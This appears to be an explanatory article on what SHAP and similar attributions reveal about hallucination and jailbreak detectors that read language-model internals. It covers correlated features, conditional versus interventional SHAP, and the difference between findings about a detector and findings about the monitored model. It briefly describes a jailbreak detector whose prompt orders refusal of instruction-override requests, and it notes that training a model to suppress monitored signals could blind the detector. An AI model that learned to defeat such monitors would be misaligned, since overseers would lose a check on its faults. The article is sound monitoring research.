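# Explaining detectors built on language model internals: what SHAP and similar attributions do and do not show

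## What is a detector built on model internals, and what does explaining it explain?

A detector built on model internals is a small classifier that takes in numbers recorded inside a large language model as it runs and estimates whether the text shows a particular fault. The usual target is hallucination, which is output that reads well but is false or unsupported by the supplied material. Another target is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get a language model past its safety training. The language model being recorded is called the monitored model. The detector is a separate and usually much smaller program that learns from those recordings, and it is easy to lose track of which of the two a finding concerns.

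Once a detector works, researchers often want to know which recorded quantities it depends on. Many use SHAP, which divides a classifier's output among its inputs, or a simpler importance score, and publish a chart that ranks the inputs. Readers tend to take the chart as a finding about the language model. Whether that is justified depends on what the inputs are and how the detector uses them.

### What a transformer computes, and what researchers can record

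Most current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the version discussed here as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present this as a running total: each block reads the vector, computes updates and adds them back. The total after a given block is the token's hidden state at that layer:

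new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update carries information from one token to another. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a score for every token so far, and the softmax function converts the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds together transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. The feed-forward update processes each position separately. The block multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last block, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into next-token probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text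 and repeats the process.

A researcher who has the weights can save every number the model computes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty by the stage they examine: the updates written by attention heads and feed-forward layers, the hidden states, the token probabilities, or the meanings of the answers. Each stage is derived from the one before and can lose information, so the choice of stage limits what a detector can find. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the hidden states alone come to about 135,000 numbers per token, counting the initial vector.

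### Probes and hand-crafted features

The direct approach is to train a classifier, called a probe, on a whole hidden state. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on the hidden state of an answer's last token, one layer at a time, for three monitored models and four datasets. At the best layer, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The setup made the task somewhat easier because the benchmarks supplied the true and false answers, so the probes classified text given to the monitored model rather than text it had generated.

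Probes detect well but are hard to interpret. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coefficients, one per hidden-state dimension, and nobody knows in advance what a given dimension stands for. Hand-crafted features avoid this problem because researchers compute them from internals with a formula they chose, so it is clear what each one measures. A common example is the entropy of a head's attention, −Σ a log a over its weights a, which is zero when all the weight is on one token and grows as the weight spreads out. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses one such feature per head, whereas a typical hidden state has 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions.

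Compression on this scale can discard information that helps detection. Aiersilan also tested attention entropy, averaged over heads. With Llama, it scored 0.941 on a dataset whose prompts include a passage of evidence, but only 0.603 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where the linear probe scored 0.914.

*HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with a fuller set of hand-crafted features. For each token of an answer, the method compares the hidden state at one layer with the hidden state two layers later. Cosine similarity measures whether the two vectors point the same way. The Wasserstein distance treats each vector, after a softmax, as a distribution and measures how much work it would take to reshape one into the other. The method averages both measures over the answer's tokens to produce features, and does the same with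 the attention data. A last group of features summarizes token probabilities, such as the lowest value of the top token's probability in the answer, or the average jump in that probability from one token to the next. A small neural network takes all these features as input. With Llama-2-7B as the monitored model, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.899 on TruthfulQA, against 0.786 for the next best method in the comparison.

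*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) adopts the method to test whether a detector trained in English works in Arabic, and vice versa. For a monitored model with 32 layers, its version produces 30 features from hidden states and 30 from attention, plus the probability summaries.

Researchers also use model internals to detect problems other than hallucination. Siska and Sankaran (2025) built *AttentionDefense* at Microsoft to detect jailbreaks. It places a short system prompt (standing instructions, such as an order to refuse any request to ignore instructions) ahead of the user's text and runs both through Phi-2, a small language model. The features are the last-layer attention weights that link the first generated token to each token of the system prompt. With 20 such tokens and 32 heads, there are 640 features. The application being protected may well run on a different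 language model, so any explanation of this detector concerns Phi-2's attention at most.

### From labeled outputs to an importance chart

Building a detector starts with labels, which define what "hallucination" or "jailbreak" means. Dasgupta and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. Alansari and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge factual correctness, and found that it agreed with a human annotator on 91.1 percent of 180 items. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, a study of jailbreak signals, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) labeled prompts by source dataset and did not check whether a prompt drew a forbidden reply. A feature that separates prompts by these labels might not separate successful attacks from failed ones.

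The features then go to a classifier. The simplest choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it with seven features that summarize output entropy, attention entropy and confidence. All seven are rescaled to a common spread before training, and their weights can serve as importance scores. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, and the attention heads with nonzero weights are treated as the important ones.

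Boosted trees are the other popular choice, usually built with the XGBoost software library. A decision tree asks a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the top token's probability ever fell below 0.2 and, if so, whether attention in layer 14 was unusually spread out. Each path through the questions ends in a number that raises or lowers the detector's score. One small tree is a poor detector, so boosting fits a second tree to the errors left by the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds, then adds up their outputs. The sum can capture thresholds and combinations of features that logistic regression misses unless someone builds them in by hand. But nobody can read hundreds of trees, so people have to rely on importance scores instead.

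Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen sound case. AUROC needs no cutoff for raising an alarm and is hard to inflate when one class is rare. *CrossHallu* shows how it can differ from F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. On an Arabic test set with Phi-4-mini as the monitored model, the detector had an F1 of 0.978 but an AUROC of only 0.570. Flagging all 206 answers would give the same F1 if 197 of them were hallucinated.

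A detector can rank inputs well on average and still not be usable as a monitor. Siska and Sankaran compared four kinds of classifier. XGBoost had the best peak F1 on known jailbreaks, at 0.95, but they chose a random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, because it was the only one of the four that could keep more than 99 percent of its alarms correct.

The last steps are to compute importance scores and write up the results. Researchers compute the scores in several ways. Dasgupta and colleagues added random noise to one feature at a time and measured how much the detector's output changed. Alansari and colleagues shuffled a group of features across test examples and measured how much AUROC fell, which is called permutation importance. Global SHAP importance averages the absolute size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset.

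Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) go through every stage in *Latent Debate*. Their monitored models answer true-or-false questions. The researchers apply the final output matrix to hidden states partway through the network, which gives a rough estimate of how far each state leans toward "True" or "False". They compute five statistics of these leanings separately for the lower, middle and upper layers, giving 15 features. An XGBoost classifier trained on these features averages an AUROC of 0.82 over six datasets, matching a probe on raw hidden states. SHAP ranks the variance of the leanings in the middle layers highest, which the researchers interpret as internal disagreement.

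### Three claims that one chart can seem to support

People have good reasons to want such a chart. Someone who runs a monitor has to decide whether to act on its alarms, and Siska and Sankaran count the lack of any explanation among the main gaps in existing jailbreak detectors. Developers want to catch a detector that has learned a shortcut. They may also want one that needs less computation. In *CodeTD* (2026), a study of hallucinations in generated code, retraining on the top-ranked 5 percent of attention features did not significantly reduce accuracy. Other researchers want to make discoveries about the model, as in *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which set out to learn from internal states why hallucinations arise. These aims call for different kinds of knowledge, and the top bar in the *Latent Debate* chart can seem to provide all of them. It could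 mean that the detector relies on middle-layer disagreement, that such disagreement accompanies hallucinations, or that it produces them.

The claim that a detector relies on a feature is about the detector alone. To support it, a researcher needs the trained classifier, a set of examples and a sound way of measuring how the output responds to its inputs, but does not need to run the monitored model. Importance scores address this claim, which is enough for spotting some shortcuts. In *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reason after a hallucination, the predictor uses features of the prompt instead of internals, and total prompt length accounts for 20.75 percent of the SHAP importance, more than any other feature. This matters to anyone planning to use the predictor on prompts of a different length. The paper adds that its SHAP values "should not be interpreted as causal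 effects".

Whether a feature is related to the failure can be tested from the data, without a detector, by comparing the feature's values in failures and in sound cases. The comparison should use examples the detector has not seen, and preferably hold obvious confounders such as length and topic fixed. Wang and colleagues found that attention entropy was higher in hallucinated outputs on both of their datasets, while the share of attention going to earlier tokens separated the two groups on news summaries but not on question answering. Chen and colleagues report that the variance of the leanings, used alone as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.91 on one dataset and 0.54 on another. These features are therefore related to failure on some datasets, but the relation depends on the dataset as much as on the feature.

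A detector can also rely little on features that are related to hallucination. In the same-language experiments of Alansari and colleagues, the hidden-state features had overwhelmingly the most permutation importance. Yet when they retrained detectors on one group of features at a time, attention alone beat hidden states alone for three of the six monitored models on English TruthfulQA, by 0.695 to 0.654 for Qwen2.5. The attention features held plenty of information about hallucination, but the full detector apparently needed little of it.

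The claim that a component produces the failure is about the monitored model. Supporting it requires an intervention that changes the internal quantity, leaves the rest of the model alone as far as possible, and tests whether failures become rarer or more frequent. Neither a high AUROC nor a high rank can replace that test, because a classifier can use information that the monitored model never uses. For example, obscure questions might separately cause middle-layer disagreement and false answers. If so, the answers would still be false after the disagreement was removed.

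Published papers shift between these claims with little warning. Chen and colleagues use SHAP to find the features that "drive hallucination predictions", which is a claim about the detector, but elsewhere they offer their features as a way to analyze "why the model hallucinates". In their impact statement, they partly qualify this by saying that the methods are not meant as definitive explanations of the monitored model's reasoning. Siska and Sankaran conclude from detection scores alone that attention to the system prompt is "an integral component in LM generations". That may well be true, but they did not test it by altering Phi-2's attention.

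Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that future work could add a corrective objective to language model training or shift a model's activations in a truthful direction during generation. If the layer-to-layer shifts that HalluShift measures are only a symptom of hallucination, training a model to suppress them could disable the detector without removing the hallucinations.

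## What does a SHAP value measure when features are correlated?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) splits a detector's score for a single input into one contribution per feature. It uses a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applying the formula to a detector requires the score the detector would give if only some of its features were available. Researchers have two common ways to calculate that score. Both lead to the same contributions when the features are independent, but when features are correlated, one method can give a feature zero contribution while the other gives it a nonzero one.

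### Dividing a score among features

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the Shapley value formula with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees arrive one at a time, and each employee's share is the change in profit when that employee arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. In a detector, the features correspond to the employees and the score to the profit.

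Let D be the full set of features, S a subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) the score when only the features in S are available. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every possible S. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and each counts for half.

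*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) sets out four properties, and this formula is the only one that satisfies all four. The contributions add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no features available. A feature that never changes v gets zero credit. Two features that change v by the same amount in every subset get equal credit. If v is the sum of two functions, a feature's credit is the sum of its credits under each. This last property lets software explain a boosted-tree detector one tree at a time and add up the results.

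Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, say these properties are one of the two justifications people give for the method. But the properties belong to v, and Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that v is not the classifier. Someone has to construct v, and under one common construction, a feature that the detector never reads still changes v and so receives credit.

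Global SHAP importance uses absolute values because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. It therefore ranks features by how far they move the score, without showing the direction. The calculation also doesn't use labels, so a feature can rank high even if it makes the detector less accurate.

### Two rules for a missing feature

A trained classifier needs a number for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the features outside S.

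Interventional SHAP fills them with values from other examples, whatever the available features happen to be:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here f is the detector, x_S holds the available values, and X_rest varies as it does across the dataset. In practice, the software takes a set of background examples, replaces the available features in each one with their values from the input being explained, runs the detector on these hybrid examples and averages the scores.

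Conditional SHAP fills the gaps only with values that tend to accompany the available ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose the available feature is an answer's lowest token probability, 0.8, and the missing feature is its average token probability. The average cannot be below the minimum, so conditional SHAP fills in only averages of 0.8 or more. Interventional SHAP would also fill in 0.4 if another answer in the dataset had that average.

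The terms vary from paper to paper. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives "marginal" as another name for the interventional version and "observational" for the conditional one. "Interventional" can be especially misleading for detectors built on internals, because the intervention changes only the detector's inputs. It doesn't change the monitored model, so it provides no evidence about what would happen if someone altered that model's attention or hidden states. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

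Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule when they introduced it in 2017, but KernelSHAP produces interventional results because it draws absent features independently of the available ones. KernelSHAP works with any classifier. It scores a sample of subsets and finds the contributions by a weighted regression. General-purpose programs use a sample because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes two billion at 31 features.

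TreeSHAP is much faster because it exploits the structure of decision trees, and it has two versions. The interventional version computes exact values for a chosen set of background examples. The path-dependent version needs no background examples. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. Its designers meant this to approximate the conditional rule, but Kumar and colleagues note that it assigns zero to any feature the trees never use, because the trees contain no information about it. If a paper says only that it used TreeSHAP, readers therefore can't tell which quantity its chart shows.

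### An example with two features

Suppose a detector receives two features and returns the first unchanged, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9, as two slightly different measures of the same kind of uncertainty might have. In the input being explained, both features equal 2.

The two rules give the same value for three of the four required scores. With no features available, the expected score is the mean of x₁, which is 0. With x₁ available, the score is 2, whether or not x₂ is also available. The rules give different expected scores when only x₂ is available.

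Under the interventional rule, x₂ has no bearing on the values that fill in for x₁, so the expected score stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives:

- x₁: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 2
- x₂: ½ × [(0 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0

Under the conditional rule, an x₂ of 2 makes a high x₁ likely. For standard Gaussian features, the expected x₁ is the correlation times x₂, or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now the averages are:

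- x₁: ½ × [(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.8)] = 1.1
- x₂: ½ × [(1.8 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.9

Both pairs add up to 2, so both explanations account for the whole score. But conditional SHAP assigns almost half of it to x₂, a feature the detector never uses.

Conditional SHAP can also give a feature more credit than the entire score. Rozenfeld derives a general formula for two correlated features in a linear classifier, and it confirms the 1.1 and 0.9. For this detector, the formula gives x₂ a credit equal to half the correlation times the value of x₂. If x₁ were 2 and x₂ were −1, x₂ would get −0.45 and x₁ would get 2.45, although the score would be only 2. Averaged over the distribution, mean absolute interventional SHAP is 0.80 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional figures are 0.50 and 0.36, so x₂ would have a sizable bar in a global chart even though the detector doesn't use it.

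The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear classifier to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with features the classifier uses.

Other importance scores answer different questions again. Coefficients are closely tied to interventional SHAP, which for a linear detector equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Gain applies to boosted trees and adds up how much each split on a feature reduced the training error. XGBoost can report it as a total or as an average per split, and the two can rank features differently. In the example, coefficients, gain and permutation importance all favor x₁:

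| Score | What it measures | x₁ and x₂ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | How far the feature's own value moves the score | 2 and 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | How far learning the feature's value moves the expected score | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Coefficient | Change in the score per unit of the feature | 1 and 0 |
| Gain | Drop in training error from splits on the feature | All on x₁, if the trees split only on x₁ |
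| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost when the feature's values are shuffled | Some loss for x₁ if it predicts the label, none for x₂ |

### What each rule costs

Interventional SHAP looks like the obvious choice in this example partly because the detector is so simple. The method combines an x₁ of 2 with values of x₂ from the whole dataset. Among real inputs with an x₁ of 2, about 95 percent have an x₂ between 0.95 and 2.65, but roughly 83 percent of the combinations fall outside that range. They don't affect the result here because the detector ignores x₂, but a detector that uses both features may give strange outputs on combinations absent from its training data.

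Suppose a second detector also returns x₁, but adds 10 whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 3. With a correlation of 0.9, a gap that wide practically never occurs, so the two detectors give the same score on every realistic input. But when interventional SHAP holds x₁ at 2 and fills in x₂, about 16 percent of the combinations have an x₂ below −1 and trigger the extra rule. The expected score with x₁ available rises from 2 to about 3.6, and the SHAP values become roughly 2.8 and −0.8. Conditional SHAP stays at 1.1 and 0.9. The interventional values describe the program correctly, since it contains a rule that involves x₂, but they are a poor guide to how it scores the answers it will actually receive.

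This problem is hard to avoid with hand-crafted features because researchers often compute several of them from the same internals. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier with features X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁X₂. If X₁ and X₂ are held fixed and X₃ is taken from another example, X₃ no longer equals their product, and the classifier scores an input that could not exist. In the *Latent Debate* detector, five statistics summarize the same set of leanings in each part of the network, which likewise limits the combinations that can occur. Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling one feature also breaks its relationship to the others.

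A classifier can also be built to produce misleading explanations by behaving differently on real inputs than on hybrids. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved fairly on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. A detector's developer has little reason to do this on purpose, but a poorly constrained classifier could produce misleading explanations by accident in a similar way.

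Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs, but it requires an estimate of how every subset of features predicts the rest. Looking for examples that match the available features exactly soon fails because there are too few. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of height, since hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall. Researchers can instead accept near matches, assume that the features are jointly Gaussian, or train another model to fill in the missing features. Each method introduces its own errors, which are hard to check outside simulated data because the correct answer is usually unknown. Conditional SHAP values therefore depend on a second statistical model as well as on the detector.

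Conditional SHAP also depends on how many versions of a feature the researcher includes. If the two-feature example gains a third feature, x₃, that is an exact copy of x₂, the average credit for x₁ falls from 1.1 to 0.8, even though the detector still uses only x₁. In two of the six possible orders x₁ comes first and gets 2, and in the other four it follows x₂ or x₃ and gets 0.2. The two unused features get 0.6 each, so together they get more credit than the only feature that affects the score. Kumar and colleagues prove the general version of this result and conclude that neither rule gives a satisfactory measure of importance. For a detector with several overlapping measures of entropy, the bars therefore partly reflect how many such measures the researchers included.

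### Choosing between the two rules

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional rule is correct and that Lundberg and Lee's original definition was a mistake. Their central example also uses f = x₁, but with two binary features that always have equal values. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives the unused feature 0.25, half the credit. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers a program receives. The properties may influence one another in unknown ways, but the program's output depends only on its inputs, which a researcher can set at will. On this view, what the software's designers regarded as a shortcut gives the right attributions, and approximating the conditional rule more closely makes them worse.

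According to Rozenfeld, conditional SHAP goes wrong because, with two features, it equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which x₁ influences x₂ and one in which x₂ influences x₁, and the correlation alone supports neither. He accepts that hybrids can fall outside the training data, but considers this a practical problem that better data or a better-behaved classifier could reduce.

Defenders of conditional SHAP point out that a model can depend on information without reading it directly. For example, a lender may remove race from a credit model but keep a postal code that largely reveals it. Interventional SHAP then gives race a value of zero, which accurately describes the model but is useless to someone looking for discrimination. Conditional SHAP can show the hidden dependence, though Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such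 a substitute.

They argue that the choice depends on the purpose, because interventional SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". Here "the model" means the classifier being explained, which in our case would be the detector and not the monitored model. They tested the idea twice. In the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the features to their average values one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional SHAP value, so the test illustrates what interventional SHAP measures more than it shows that the method works.

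In the second, more informative test, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Conditional SHAP divided the credit among the genes in each group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP's did. However, interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

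Chen, Covert and colleagues likewise recommend both versions, one for learning how a classifier's output depends on its inputs and the other for learning what information it draws on. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". Much of the disagreement disappears once a researcher says which claim the chart should support. If the claim is that a detector relies on a feature, interventional SHAP is the better match, provided that the detector behaves sensibly on the hybrids. A conditional value can be above zero even if the detector does not use the feature.

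Although conditional SHAP is called "true to the data", it does not show that a feature is related to hallucination, because it explains the detector's score and does not use the labels. In the two-feature example, x₂ received 0.9 because it predicts x₁, and it would have received the same value if x₁ had nothing to do with hallucination. Conditional SHAP did well in the drug-response test because the regression had learned something real about the response. With a weak detector, it divides credit among the features that predict the detector's score, even though that score is a poor guide to hallucination. Interventional SHAP cannot establish the relation either, since a detector can use an unrelated feature to cancel noise in another one. Comparing the feature directly with the labels is a better test.

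Interventional SHAP also has trouble with near-duplicate features, even when it is used only to describe the detector. If x₁ and x₂ are highly correlated, three detectors that return x₁, x₂ or their average will score most inputs almost identically. Yet at (2, 2) their interventional values are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), while their conditional values only range from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1). Chance may determine which of these detectors training produces, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) accordingly compares ranking a collinear pair to a coin flip.

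### Objections to the formula itself

Some critics argue that Shapley values mislead even when the features are independent and the choice of rule therefore makes no difference. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies classifiers with yes-or-no features, where every combination of values is equally likely. In one example with three features, the classifier returns x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0.

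For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0 guarantees that output whatever x₃ is, and no smaller set of features does so. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such minimal sufficient set. By that definition x₃ is irrelevant here, yet its exact Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of 0.

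They found classifiers with four features for which an irrelevant feature gets more credit than a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the same researchers extended the result to classifiers with any number of yes-or-no features. They also compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six datasets, and the two feature rankings matched completely for only 113. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) concluded that these scores could mislead people in high-stakes settings such as medical diagnosis.

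The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on how relevance is defined. Once x₁ is known to be 1, x₃ does not affect the output. Shapley values also average over cases in which x₁ is unknown, and in half of those cases the classifier returns x₃. When no features are known, the expected output is 1/2, and learning that x₃ is 1 raises it to 3/4. The value of 1/8 therefore correctly reflects that x₃ raises the output relative to an average input, even though x₃ makes no difference for this one. Sufficient sets are the better tool for finding which features are enough to determine a prediction, though they take a lot of computation to find for large classifiers. The difference between the two definitions matters when someone reviews a single alarm. If a boosted-tree detector uses an attention feature only for short answers, SHAP can still give that feature a nonzero value when explaining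 an alarm about a long one.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version January 2024) raises a broader objection. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function when the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Interventional SHAP meets both conditions, but the values 1.1 and 0.9 show that conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense, because x₂ gets credit even though the detector f = x₁ doesn't use it.

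Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any classifier family rich enough to include piecewise-linear functions, SHAP and similar attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the output changes when a feature changes. This condition holds for neural networks but not for linear classifiers, whose attributions reveal the coefficients.

A SHAP value compares an input with the average, so it doesn't show what a small change to the input would do, which is what many readers want to know. Suppose a detector's only feature is attention entropy, and its score climbs steeply as entropy rises from low to medium, peaks, and then declines slowly. An answer with fairly high entropy can score well above average, which gives entropy a positive SHAP value, even though raising the entropy a little further would lower the score. Another answer might have exactly the average score, and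 so a SHAP value of zero, at a point where the curve is steep and a small change in entropy would change the score considerably. The same ambiguity affects boosted trees, although their scores change in steps rather than smoothly.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that SHAP misleads for every detector. But it does show that a positive SHAP value does not prove that more of a feature means a higher score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the classifier repeatedly instead. For a small detector, it takes little compute to change the feature, run the detector again and record the score.

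### Do low bars mean that internals add little?

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallucination detector for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The detector's importance chart seems to be strong evidence against using internals. For each question, the method samples many answers, asks for a step-by-step answer and rewords the question to see whether the answer changes. It turns the results into 31 features for a boosted-tree classifier. Fifteen features use only the text of the answers. Others summarize token probabilities, for example as the average gap between the two highest-scoring tokens. The researchers trained and tested the detector on 7,617 examples from seven question-answering datasets and report an average AUROC of 0.812.

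Bera and colleagues rank the features by gain in XGBoost. Three measures of entropy come first, with 11.6, 11.5 and 7.1 percent of the total, or 30.2 percent together. These measures overlap; for example, the detector includes versions of semantic entropy based on 5 and on 20 samples. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and is high when the answers fall into many groups. The first feature that requires internals ranks twelfth with 2.3 percent, and the next three have between 2.1 and 2.2 percent. The researchers take this as confirmation that a detector without access to internals "loses minimal information".

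The gain figures alone do not support that conclusion. Gain records which features the trees split on. If an internal feature carries much the same information as semantic entropy, a tree that has already split on semantic entropy has little error left for the internal feature to remove. Conditional SHAP would probably have given the internal features more credit for the same detector, because it would also credit them for any correlation with semantic entropy.

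The internal features also look unimportant in the chart largely because their share of the gain is split among so many of them. The chart lists 15 features, which together hold 65.7 percent of the gain. If the shares sum to 100 percent, the 16 unlisted features hold the other 34.3 percent, or about 2.1 percent each on average, almost as much as the feature in fifteenth place. Only 15 or so of the 31 features can be computed from text alone, and 11 of those are in the chart, so most of the unlisted features must be internal. All the internal features together would then account for around 30 percent of the gain, about the same as the three entropy measures.

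Cluster entropy, the highest-ranked feature at 11.6 percent, has an AUROC of only 0.281 when its raw value serves as the detector. (The paper's text sometimes assigns the 11.6 percent to another entropy measure, but its table gives it to cluster entropy.) An AUROC this far below chance means the feature is informative, because its value is usually lower for hallucinations than for correct answers. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.719, well above the 0.595 of the best single feature in the comparison. Bera and colleagues instead treat 0.281 as a weak result and argue that it shows how essential it is to combine features.

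Decision trees can use a feature in either direction, so a reversed sign would not hurt the detector's performance. The reversal could come from how the researchers coded the feature, or it could be real. They report that Mistral tends to make up answers to unanswerable questions without showing uncertainty, and if those false answers are similar to each other, hallucinations would have low entropy. Plotting cluster entropy for correct and hallucinated answers in each dataset would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the low AUROC is not evidence that the feature works only in combination with others.

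The paper's better evidence on the value of internals comes from retraining the detector with fewer features. With all 31 features, the detector had an AUROC of 0.789. With only four text-based features, including two of the entropy measures, it reached 0.780. The other 27 features, including the internal ones, therefore added only 0.009, which is less than the variation between random seeds. A version with ten features scored 0.766, lower than the version with four, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

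This supports a narrower claim than the chart seemed to: on these datasets, BEACON's internal features improve little on its text-based ones. The researchers neither removed the internal features alone nor trained a detector on only those features, so the internal features may still contain much of the same information as the text-based ones. That would matter to someone with access to the monitored model, because token probabilities come from a single answer, while semantic entropy requires several. The result is also weak evidence about internals in general, because the internal signals in the chart summarize token probabilities. Hidden states, which Aiersilan's probes used successfully, could contain information that those summaries leave out.

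## Would the same features come out on top if the detector were trained again?

Detectors that behave almost identically can have very different SHAP charts. For example, three detectors could return x₁, x₂ and the average of the two. If the features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98, x₁ and x₂ differ by only about 0.16 on a typical input, so the detectors would raise mostly the same alarms. But x₁ ranks first in the first detector's chart, x₂ ranks first in the second's, and the two features tie in the third's.

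Each chart correctly describes its own detector. But when a research team publishes a chart from just one detector, readers may assume, without evidence, that another team would find the same order of features.

A Rashomon set contains every detector of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Correlation between features makes the set larger. If the average of x₁ and x₂ is the best linear predictor, moving an amount d of weight from x₂ to x₁ raises the mean squared error by 2d²(1 − r), where r is their correlation. Moving all the weight to x₁ (d = 0.5) raises the error by 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, but by only 0.01 if their correlation is 0.98.

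### How boosting can settle on one of two equals

A large Rashomon set matters in practice only if training produces different members of it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that boosted trees tend to do so. When x₁ and x₂ are about equally useful, chance variation in the training sample decides which one the first tree splits on. If it splits on x₁, the second tree fits the errors that remain, and both features are now less useful because the first tree has already captured part of what they share. According to the paper, x₁ keeps a slight advantage because the earlier split affects the remaining errors. Over hundreds of trees, this advantage builds into a large share of the splits and therefore of the SHAP importance. The paper calls this first-mover bias.

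It is not obvious that x₁ keeps its advantage. In a simpler kind of boosting, each round subtracts a multiple of the chosen feature. If the target is x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, both start with a covariance of 1.9 with the target. After the first round subtracts 0.1 × x₁, the remainder has a covariance of 1.80 with x₁ and 1.81 with x₂, so x₂ is now ahead. If x₁ keeps its lead in boosted trees, the cause must be how trees split or the noise of a finite sample. The researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis, supported mainly by their experiments.

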